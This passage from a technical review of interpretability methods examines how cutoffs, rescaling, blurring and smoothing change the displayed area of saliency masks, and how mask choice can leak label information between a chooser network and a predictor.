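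The best cutoff also depends on the purpose. *AutoThreshold* (2026), which trains a model to predict one cutoff per picture, notes that different measures of success lead to different cutoffs. In the ten-position map, suppose the object fills the four strongest positions. A cutoff of 0.5 highlights two of them and no background, while a cutoff of one fifth of the maximum highlights all four and two background positions. A doctor who must not miss a lesion might prefer the second cutoff.

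Sometimes no cutoff can isolate the whole object. Choe and colleagues give the example of a classifier for which water is a stronger sign of a duck than the duck's feet are. Any cutoff low enough to include the feet also includes the water. As with the Waterbirds heatmaps, a map that shows the water may still describe the classifier correctly.

Tuning cutoffs on annotated pictures can be a problem for explanations. A common benchmark for chest X-rays uses fixed cutoffs of 0.235 and 0.706, which *CLARiTy* (2025) criticises because nobody calibrated them to the model or the data. The ten-position map, divided by its maximum, would show 60% of its positions at the lower cutoff and 20% at the higher one. *CLARiTy* instead fits two cutoffs, a blur width and two other settings for each medical finding, using boxes that annotators drew. That makes sense for locating disease, but the displayed box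 then depends partly on where annotators expect the disease to be.

### Rescaling and keeping the largest region

Rescaling a map before applying the cutoff can change the displayed area as much as changing the cutoff. One method divides every value by the maximum. Another, min–max rescaling, first subtracts the minimum, so the values run from 0 to 1.

Min–max rescaling and division by the maximum differ most when a heatmap has a very low minimum. If one of the weakest positions in the ten-position map were −1 instead of 0.05, min–max rescaling would raise the other values so much that a cutoff of 0.4 would show 90% of the map. After division by the maximum, the same cutoff would show 40%. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) found such low values in many pictures and got more consistent results by dividing by the maximum and ignoring negative values. Choe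 and colleagues used min–max rescaling throughout, so their comparison does not show how the localization methods would rank with division by the maximum.

Learned masks have no negative values, but the heatmaps that papers print beside them often do. A difference in displayed area between the two may therefore come from how the values were rescaled for display.

After applying a cutoff, many programs keep only the largest connected region and draw a box around it, so a small change in the cutoff can move the box to a different region. Suppose a map has a wide, faint region with values of 0.3 and a separate small, strong one with values of 0.9. At a cutoff of 0.25, the box surrounds the faint region. Raising the cutoff to 0.35 removes that region, and the box moves to the strong one.

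*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) compared boxes drawn around all of a map's highlighted pixels with boxes drawn around only the largest highlighted region. At the same cutoff, the first box was 4.74 times the size of the second for a method called PACE, and 1.31 times for CAM. Across 13 types of map, the more fragmented ones were more sensitive to the rule for drawing the box. The paper treats this as a diagnostic relationship, not a law, because all 13 came from one network design and most shared the same underlying map or network.

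Two other rules avoid the jumps. The first draws a box around everything above the cutoff. This box can only shrink as the cutoff rises, but it may include a lot of empty space. The second selects only the region that contains the map's highest point. That region stays selected at every cutoff, but the rule hides any other region that mattered.

### Blurring a finished mask

Blurring reduces speckle, but it also makes a binary mask sensitive to the cutoff again. Take a row of ten positions with three switched on:

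0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0

A simple blur replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour:

0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 0

The mean is still 30%, so a paper that gives only the activation rate would report no change. The displayed area now depends on the cutoff:

- "Above 0.5" shows 20%, because the isolated position disappears.
- "At least 0.5" shows 30%, the original mask.
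- "At least 0.25" shows 70%, because the neighbours of every "on" position appear too.

A second pass of the same blur can join separate regions. The fifth position and both of its neighbours were off in the original mask, but after two passes the fifth position has a value of 0.125. With a cutoff of "at least 0.125", the map then shows positions two to nine as one region covering 80% of the row. A reader would see a single large object, although the network had selected two small areas.

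Blurring can also determine where a map seems to peak. Fong and colleagues blurred their combined masks before testing whether the peak fell on the object. The blur had a standard deviation of 9% of the picture's shorter side, or about 20 pixels for a picture 224 pixels wide. Because blurring averages each point with its neighbors, the peak's location depends partly on the shape of the surrounding region.

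### Penalising rough masks during training

Designers can instead encourage smooth masks during training, so that the predictor works with the same smooth mask that readers see. The usual penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values. Formby and colleagues use squared differences:

average of (value below − value)² + average of (value to the right − value)²

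The penalty is small for a compact region, because only its outline contributes, and large for scattered dots. If a random 29% of the positions in a picture are on, the penalty is about 0.8. If the same share forms one square in a picture 224 pixels wide, the penalty is about 0.01.

In a picture 32 pixels wide, a square of the same relative size has a penalty of about 0.07, seven times as much, because its outline takes up a larger share of the pixels. The same penalty weight therefore penalizes outlines more heavily in small pictures, and a result from small pictures may not hold for large ones.

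Squaring the differences also favours gradual edges. A single step from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty with either squared or absolute differences. If the change takes four equal steps, the absolute differences still add up to 1, but the squared differences add up to only 0.25. Gradual edges contain intermediate values, so the cutoff matters more. Formby and colleagues write that total variation preserves sharp boundaries, which describes the absolute version better than the squared version they use.

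The equivalent for text is Lei and colleagues' penalty on every switch between kept and dropped words. If the row of ten positions above stands for ten words, the mask has four switches. Three adjacent kept words in the middle of the sentence would produce only two.

This penalty can lead the chooser to keep words that the predictor does not need. Filling the three-word gap in the example removes two switches and adds three words. If the penalty for a switch is more than one and a half times the penalty for a word, the longer selection has the lower total penalty, even if the extra words don't improve the prediction. The resulting phrase may be easier to read, but it includes some words only because they lie between useful ones.

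### Smoothing that keeps full values

Ordinary blurring lowers the value of an isolated "on" position. Fong and colleagues avoid this with max-convolution, which takes the largest weighted value nearby instead of the average:

m(u) = the largest value of k(u − v) · m̄(v) over all positions v

Here m̄ is the mask before smoothing, m is the smoothed mask, and the weight k is 1 at distance zero and falls with distance. Because a position's own weight is 1, smoothing never lowers its value, so an "on" position stays fully on. The smoothed mask cannot change more steeply than k does, so the designer's choice of k limits how steep its edges can be.

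With a weight of 1 for the position itself and 0.5 for its neighbours, the row of ten becomes:

0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0

All three "on" positions keep their full value, but the mean rises from 30% to 50%. Applying max-convolution only to the printed figure would make the selection look larger than the one the network used.

Fong and colleagues prevent this mismatch by applying their area penalty to the smoothed mask, so the area that smoothing adds counts towards the target. The penalty conflicts slightly with smoothing, because it pushes values towards 0 or 1 while smoothing creates intermediate values along every edge. This matters less in a large picture than in a row of ten, because edges make up a smaller part of the mask.

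Training uses a softer version of the maximum because the exact maximum passes a gradient to only one position. This version is a weighted average that strongly favours large values, and its temperature controls how close it is to an ordinary average or a true maximum.

### Enlarging a 7 by 7 grid

Image networks often compute masks on a coarse grid, and enlarging the grid to the size of the picture is another form of smoothing. On a 7 by 7 grid, each position covers 2.0% of the picture. If the program copies each value into a square block, one "on" position fills that same share of the enlarged mask at any cutoff.

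Many programs instead use bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values to hide the blocks. A single "on" position becomes a peak that slopes down to zero at the centres of the neighbouring positions. Away from the picture's border, this peak covers 1.3% of the picture at a cutoff of 0.5 and 3.9% at a cutoff of 0.2, even though the network's yes-or-no output is the same in both cases.

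Interpolation also makes the outline look more precise than the grid allows. In a picture 224 pixels wide, where each grid position covers 32 by 32 pixels, a mask needs at least four positions to cover an object of 40 by 40 pixels. Together, those positions have about 2.6 times the object's area. If a smooth curve follows the object more closely than that, some of its shape must come from interpolation or chance.

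Pang and colleagues enlarge a 7 by 7 map to 56 by 56 before applying the cutoff, so each original value influences at least 64 positions in the final mask. They check the mask by giving the network only the part of the input inside it and comparing the network's prediction with its original prediction.

### The case for smoothing and its limits

The main argument for smoothing is that unrestricted masks can exploit quirks of the network. A mask for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 adjustable values. Fong and colleagues cite earlier work by Fong and Vedaldi, in which a search for masks that strongly affect the output usually found pathological masks. These trigger adversarial effects, in which small changes that are meaningless to a person shift the network's answer. Smoothing rules out most such patterns because it prevents the mask from switching single pixels on and off.

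The argument for smoothing is strong when a mask is optimised separately for each picture. It is weaker when the smoothing is applied only to the figure, because a blur added afterwards makes the pixels that the optimisation exploited harder to see but can't change which pixels those were.

Formby and colleagues tested whether smoothness helps by training on CIFAR-100 with and without the total variation penalty. The table gives their results in percent.

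| Training | Insertion score | Accuracy, mask on | Accuracy, mask off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the smoothness penalty | 58.9 | 67.3 | 74.6 |
| With the smoothness penalty | 61.1 | 67.2 | 73.8 |

The insertion score improved by 2.2 points. Formby and colleagues write that smoothness also improves predictive performance, but both accuracy figures are slightly lower with it. They don't report how much results vary between training runs, so differences this small may be noise.

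Smooth masks may also score higher on the insertion test because of their smoothness alone. As the test adds pixels, a smooth mask reveals whole patches of the image, while a rough one reveals scattered dots. A classifier may recognise patches more easily, even if both masks identify the important areas equally well. Blurring the rough mask until it is as smooth as the other would make the comparison fairer.

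Smooth edges may have another drawback. On ImageNet, confidence rose a little when the test added the last 20% of the pixels. In pictures with this rise, Formby and colleagues found that these lowest-ranked pixels often traced the outlines of the main structures. They suggest that confidence rose because the pixels completed the boundary between object and background, although the rise occurred mostly in pictures that the classifier got wrong. If they are right, some of the pixels just outside a smooth mask matter more than their low values suggest.

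Stronger constraints can determine a mask's shape almost entirely. Karimzadeh and colleagues define each closed outline with only 13 numbers in their main experiments, and they penalise fast wiggles. The masks became nearly circular under a strong penalty and were more irregular under a weak one. In their example, the masks still located the same object at every setting.

The location of a smooth mask is therefore better evidence than its outline. The penalty may have made the mask round and kept it in one piece. The method cannot produce a mask with a hole or with two separate parts unless the user asks for more than one outline. Karimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that it handles elongated objects poorly. An object four times as long as it is wide fills only 30% of the smallest circle that contains it, so most of a circular mask around it would be background.

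Their results do not show that tidier shapes are more faithful to the model. They measured faithfulness by how well a map's importance values match the drop in the model's confidence when they remove parts of the picture. For an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, the outlines scored 0.05 and the pixel masks of Fong and colleagues scored 0.09, with widely overlapping margins of error. For a second network, DINO, the outlines scored 0.045 in the paper's main results but −0.033 for the same test in its appendix. The claim that outlines are more faithful for DINO depends on which figure is correct.

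A tidy region can also match annotations without any information from the network. As a control, Choe and colleagues placed the same blurred spot at the centre of every picture. The box around the spot matched the object in 52.5% of ImageNet pictures, compared with an average of 63.5% for CAM, and in 59.7% of bird pictures, compared with 68.8% for CAM. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, so smoothing that pulls a map towards one central region could raise its score without making it a better explanation.

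Smoothing suits some tasks better than others. Formby and colleagues state that their penalties are meant for tasks with distinct objects, not those where the evidence is a texture or a diffuse pattern. If a classifier recognises a disease from tiny dots scattered across a scan, an accurate mask would be scattered too, and a smoothness penalty would push it towards connected regions that don't match the disease. Smoothing is a reasonable default when evidence other than the smooth mask itself suggests that the relevant features are compact.

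### What to report with a displayed map

Measures that cover every cutoff make comparisons between methods fairer. Choe and colleagues recommend the area under the precision-recall curve when human outlines are available, and accuracy at each method's best cutoff when only boxes are available. *Region-CAM* (2025) reports localisation accuracy averaged over all cutoffs from 0 to 1, along with a curve showing how accuracy changes with the cutoff. These scores describe the map as a whole, but a figure shows it at only one cutoff.

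A paper should therefore also describe how it made the figure:

- the target rate, and the realised rate before any processing
- the size of the original grid and the method of enlargement
- any rescaling or blurring, and whether the predictor received the smoothed mask or only the figure shows it
- the exact cutoff rule, including how it treats ties, and whether the program removed smaller regions
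- the displayed area of the picture shown, with the areas at a lower and a higher cutoff

Cleaning up a map can remove information, so it is useful to print the unprocessed map next to the finished one. Deelaka, Wickremasinghe and colleagues (2024), in *Fill in the Blanks*, visualise how a classifier would complete the hidden parts of a picture. Converting the result to black and white made it sharper but removed faint patterns that they think may come from other possible classes.

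Most of these details fit in a caption. Here is an invented example for a mask on a 7 by 7 grid: "The target rate was 25%, and the realised rate was 22% on the test set and 24% in this picture. Each grid cell is enlarged to a square block, with no blurring. The highlighted area, where the mask is at least 0.5, covers 22% of the picture (it would cover 29% with a threshold of 0.25 and 18% with 0.75)."

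## Whether the highlighted region is what the model used

Even a carefully documented map misleads if the prediction depended on something outside the highlighted region. A mask inside the model seems to rule this out, because whatever it sets to zero never reaches the predictor. Alshami and colleagues say their masks establish a "what you see causes what you get" relationship. Lai, Li and colleagues (2021) write in *Information Bottleneck Approach to Spatial Attention Learning* that some earlier on-or-off masks completely stop information in hidden pixels from reaching the output.

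The argument holds for the values that the mask removes, but hidden pixels can still affect the prediction. The chooser usually takes the whole input, so a hidden pixel can change where the mask falls, and the predictor can learn from the mask's position. If the mask acts on a feature map, the network has already mixed information from across the picture before masking. Both are forms of leakage, in which information reaches the prediction even though the map suggests that the mask removed it.

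### What the position of a mask can reveal

Suppose a mask keeps exactly one cell of a 7 by 7 grid. A choice among 49 cells can carry log₂ 49, or about 5.6 bits, while identifying one of ten digits takes only about 3.3 bits. The chooser could therefore recognise the digit itself and switch on the first cell for a 0, the second for a 1, and so on. The predictor would only have to look up which cell is on, and the contents of that cell would be irrelevant.

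| Cells kept | Activation rate | Possible masks | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 49 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 4% | 1,176 | 10.2 |
| 12 | 24% | about 92 billion | 36.4 |
| 24 | 49% | about 63 trillion | 45.8 |
| 49 | 100% | 1 | 0 |

The positions of two kept cells are enough to encode any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a low target rate does not prevent this kind of signalling. The figures are upper limits, because smooth masks have fewer possible shapes and a predictor that averages all the kept cells cannot easily recover their positions. But separating waterbirds from landbirds takes only one bit, such as whether the mask lies mostly on the left or the right.

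A penalty on mask size can even encourage signalling. *Have We Learned to Explain?* proves this for a chooser and predictor trained together, when the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many positions as classes. The pair then scores best by keeping at most one position, because each extra position increases the penalty without improving the prediction. If the label is uncertain, different masks can represent different probabilities.

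The paper's experiments on handwritten digits show that this happens in practice. The method from *Learning to Explain* kept one pixel per picture, and its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits correctly. To test how well the visible pixels alone could predict the digit, the team trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on randomly masked pictures. A random mask has no connection to the label, so EVAL-X can learn only from the visible values. The table gives accuracy in percent.

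| Method | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Explain*, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

The first three methods train the chooser and predictor together. BASE-X kept few or no pixels for some 1s and 7s, so even a nearly empty mask could identify a digit. The team set each method to keep as few pixels as possible while accuracy stayed within 5% of a model given the full image, a rule that a designer might well use to pick a target rate. For *Learning to Explain*, this rule led to the one-pixel mask, the clearest case of signalling.

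EVAL-X probably exaggerates the problem for very sparse masks. Its training masks keep each pixel with probability one half, so nearly all of them keep between 350 and 434 of the 784 pixels, and a one-pixel mask almost never occurs. INVASE's result also suggests this, because its accuracy fell by 43 points even though its masks kept much the same pixels for every digit, which left little room for signalling. A fairer evaluator would also train on random masks at the target rate.

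The same pattern appeared on chest X-rays, where about half the patients had an enlarged heart. *Learning to Explain* scored 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% with EVAL-X, which is close to guessing. Two radiologists ranked four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions gave enough information for the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

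As a remedy, the paper proposes REAL-X, which trains the predictor on random masks, as EVAL-X does, and trains the chooser to select whatever helps that predictor. Because the predictor never trains on the chooser's masks, the two cannot develop a shared code.

### Hidden features that decide what the mask keeps

Signalling can also occur when every highlighted feature is relevant. *Have We Learned to Explain?* gives the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. A heart scan best predicts the risk of death if troponin is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if troponin is normal. A mask that shows only the scan or only the X-ray omits the troponin result that determined which one mattered.

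*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding in a way that covers such cases. A mask encodes the label if knowing which positions it chose helps predict the label beyond what can be predicted from the values at those positions. A mask that always keeps the same positions therefore never encodes the label.

They illustrate the definition with three coin flips, a, b and c. If c is heads, the label copies a with 90% probability, and otherwise it copies b with 90% probability. If a mask shows whichever of a and b matters, someone who knows the rule can predict the label 90% of the time. The value of the displayed coin alone would predict it only 70% of the time, because any given coin is irrelevant to the label half the time. The other 20 percentage points come from the hidden coin c, which the choice of mask reveals.

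A low target rate can force this kind of omission. EVAL-X scores a mask by the average log probability it gives the right answer, so scores closer to zero are better. In the coin example, with a budget of one coin, the encoding mask scores −0.44, which is better than the −0.61 for a mask that always shows *a*. With a budget of two, a mask can show both *c* and the coin that matters, which scores −0.33.

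The team found the same effect in pictures made of four patches, two showing colours and two showing a cat or dog, where the colour determined which animal patch gave the label. The team's measure, STRIPE-X, takes the EVAL-X score and subtracts a penalty for whatever the choice of mask reveals beyond the visible values.

| What the mask keeps | Encodes the label? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
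| The colour and the animal that matters | No | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| The same animal patch every time | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal that matters | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The single patch that best fits the answer | Yes | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A patch whose position signals the answer | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X ranks the complete mask first but ranks two encoding masks above the fixed patch. STRIPE-X ranks both non-encoding masks above all three encoding masks. However, STRIPE-X depends on estimates from trained models, and its heavy penalty could give a non-encoding mask a bad score if those estimates are poor.

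When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one patch, it kept only the animal that mattered in every picture. Training on random masks prevents an arbitrary code, but under that limit REAL-X cannot include a second patch that the explanation needs. Without the limit, REAL-X selected the deciding feature in every example in the synthetic tests of *Have We Learned to Explain?*, while the methods that train the two networks together did so in 24% to 62% of examples. But up to 11% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1% to 3% for INVASE and BASE-X.

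A similar weakness appears with text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) selected words for their statistical link to the predicted label, using nothing from the model except its predictions. Ten tokens per film review gave 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X. A word such as "terrible" usually goes with a bad review, even when it describes the reviewer's day rather than the film.

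Asking a language model to show everything it used may not help either. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews with one adjective for the day and one for the film. Some reviews ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They told the model to select all the words it had based its choice on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the right adjective but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

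### Why a deep cell shows more than its own square

When a 7 by 7 mask is overlaid on a photograph, each cell covers one small square, but the features in that cell come from a much larger area. ConvNeXt-tiny, the network in most of the tests by Alshami and colleagues, uses filters seven positions wide, so each one reaches three positions in every direction. Its last stage applies three of these filters in a row, which gives a reach of nine positions on a grid seven wide. The features in every cell can therefore depend on the entire photograph. Nearby pixels usually have more influence than distant ones, but the mask does not limit the influence of the distant ones.

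The team's masks act only after the network has processed the whole picture. Switching off the cells over the water therefore removes the features at those positions, but not any information about the water that has already spread into the bird's cells. The networks that compute the masks also average over the whole grid, so each mask value can depend on any part of the picture. The claim "What you see causes what you get" is therefore accurate for the final feature map but not for the pixels under the overlay.

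The team placed the masks there after first trying the bottom-up design, whose masks between successive layers mostly stayed fully on. It had left out skip connections, which carry earlier features past a mask, because they make the feature maps dense again and so hide the regions the network used. The team attributes the failure to deep layers needing information from shallow ones to make sense of a scene.

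The team's top-down design avoids this problem by applying the masks later, but that weakens the guarantee because the unmasked network, much like the skip connections, carries information from every region to the point where the masks act. The bottom-up masks would have given a stronger guarantee if they had removed anything. The team notes that feature maps lose spatial precision in deeper layers, but uses this to argue for masks at several depths.

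Lai and colleagues also compute their masks from a network's intermediate features. They add a penalty on the total information that reaches the predictor. This penalty limits both kinds of leakage but cannot eliminate them, because any limit loose enough to let the answer through also lets through a code that stands for the answer.

Formby and colleagues mask the pixels before they reach the classifier, which prevents hidden content from leaking through feature maps. Smaller leaks remain because soft mask values let faint traces of the picture through, and the noise that replaces hidden pixels copies the average brightness and spread of the whole picture, including the hidden part. The chooser also receives the whole picture, so the mask's shape can still convey the class. For example, a bird-shaped patch surrounded by noise suggests a bird whatever the patch contains. Their classifier must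 also label unmasked pictures, which encourages it to learn from image content but does not stop it from using the outline as well.

A researcher could measure the two kinds of leakage separately by altering only the hidden pixels:

1. Keep the original mask and run the predictor again. With a binary mask on pixels and a constant fill, the prediction cannot change. With a mask on features, any change measures leakage through the feature map.
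2. Let the chooser compute a new mask for the altered picture. Any further change in the prediction comes from the choice of mask.

Alshami and colleagues' ablation tests cover the rate penalty, the extra losses, and the number, placement and starting values of the masks, but not this comparison.

### Mosaics with a known answer

Mosaics let researchers check a mask against the region that determines the label. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) built inputs from nine segments, only one of which determines the label. A focus network scores each segment separately, softmax turns the scores into weights, and a classifier receives the weighted average. The training data contain labels but do not identify which segment determines them. They count the focus as correct when that segment gets the highest weight.

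In three simple examples, the model reached 100% accuracy while its focus was correct only about 70% of the time. The causes differed:

- The focus network scored one of the three classes below the background, and the classifier learned to recognise the resulting mixture as that class.
- The focus network was too simple to separate the right segments from the background, and the classifier compensated for its errors.
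- The classifier could read the label from a plain average of all nine segments, so the focus network had little reason to improve.

In all three cases, the right segment kept some weight and could still influence the answer. A figure that showed only the segment with the most weight would have highlighted the wrong one in about three out of ten mosaics. The team also noticed that the weights were usually spread out when the focus was wrong but the answer was right, which suggested that sparser weights might help.

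They tested this on mosaics of nine small photographs, one showing a car, plane or bird and eight showing other things. The classifier received a weighted average of either the pictures or features that the focus network had computed from them. Each cell of the table gives, in order, the percentage accuracy, the percentage of mosaics with correct focus, and the average number of segments with a weight above 1%.

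| Method | Averaging pictures | Averaging features |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0 / 79.8 / 4.2 | 95.1 / 86.2 / 4.7 |
| Softmax with a penalty on spread-out weights | 94.8 / 80.0 / 3.5 | 95.4 / 83.6 / 3.6 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8 / 91.4 / 1.9 | 94.2 / 85.5 / 2.5 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2 / 91.1 / 2.6 | 95.1 / 91.3 / 4.8 |
| Hard attention | 92.1 / 87.6 / 1.3 | 74.5 / 86.5 / 1.5 |

Sparser weights did not reliably improve the focus. The penalty reduced the number of active segments but did not make the focus more accurate. Sparsemax raised correct focus by 12 points when the model averaged pictures, but not when it averaged features. Spherical softmax, which squares the scores before dividing by their total, had the best focus when the model averaged features, even though it spread its weights as widely as ordinary softmax.

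Hard attention gives the classifier only the top segment at test time, so a wrong focus should lower accuracy, as it did with pictures. If the classifier were always right when the focus was correct and otherwise guessed among three classes, its accuracy would be 91.7%, close to the measured 92.1%. Accuracy is therefore a more reliable sign of correct focus here than with softmax, although it was 3 points lower. With features, it was 21 points lower than with softmax.

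One published result seems to contradict this. On an artificial dataset, hard attention reached 97.3% accuracy with only 12.1% correct focus. Those figures do not fit the method as Pandey and colleagues describe it. The background segments are unrelated to the label, so a classifier that received one in 88% of cases should have been right in fewer than half. One of the figures may be wrong, or the team may have measured it differently.

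Hard attention is also safer in these mosaics than in a typical masked network. The focus network processes one segment at a time, and the classifier is not given the chosen segment's position, so the focus network's choice of position cannot pass information to the classifier. The choosers of Alshami and colleagues and of Formby and colleagues process the whole picture, and their classifiers have no such restriction.

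*Feature salience* (2026) tests heatmaps in a similar way, by adding watermarks to pictures. In one experiment, the researchers inverted the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark colours instead of bright ones. The classifiers performed about as well as before, but the heatmap methods no longer behaved consistently. The paper suggests that two of them, GradientSHAP and LRP-ε, react strongly to the raw pixel values. It concludes that heatmaps reflect a feature's salience, not its usefulness for the task.

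The experiment's design would also suit trained masks, which it did not involve. A researcher could place the only useful cue in a known part of each picture and train masks at several target rates. The researcher would then know in advance the smallest rate that can cover the cue, and any accuracy above chance at a lower rate, or with the cue hidden, would reveal leakage.

### A sufficient region is not a complete account

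Even without leakage, a mask shows only what was enough for the prediction. If a network can recognise a duck from either its head or its feet, a lower target rate makes the mask more likely to show just one of them. Formby and colleagues warn that their masks do not recover every feature that contributed to the decision.

If the classifier gives different answers with and without the mask, something outside the highlighted region influenced the unmasked prediction. On CIFAR-100, the two accuracies are 6.8 points apart, so the answers must differ on at least 6.8% of the test pictures. On ImageNet, the minimum is 1.7%. The true shares are probably higher, since the masked classifier can be right on some pictures that the unmasked one gets wrong, and vice versa.

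Formby and colleagues treat agreement as strong causal evidence that the region is sufficient. That is reasonable if the mask's shape does not reveal the answer, but agreement does not show that the unmasked prediction relied on the same region. The classifier might recognise a jay from its feathers when the mask is on and from the surrounding forest when it is off. Hiding the highlighted region and keeping the rest would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the classifier still gives the same answer, the region was sufficient but not necessary.

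A mask can also hide evidence against the answer. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, give the example of a hospital note stating that a patient "denies chest pain". The chance of readmission might be 55% given the full note but look like 80% with "denies" left out. They prove that an explanation computed from the true label can predict that label better than the full input. A mask computed from the input alone cannot do so on average, but it can still make individual predictions look too certain. The porcupine photograph of Fong and colleagues, which scored higher with a mask than without, may be such a case.

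To reduce this risk, Jethani and colleagues recommend choosing features that keep every class's probability close to its value for the full input, instead of features that favour one class. A user can check a finished mask by comparing the model's confidence with and without it. If the model is much more confident with the mask on, the hidden part probably contained evidence for a different answer.
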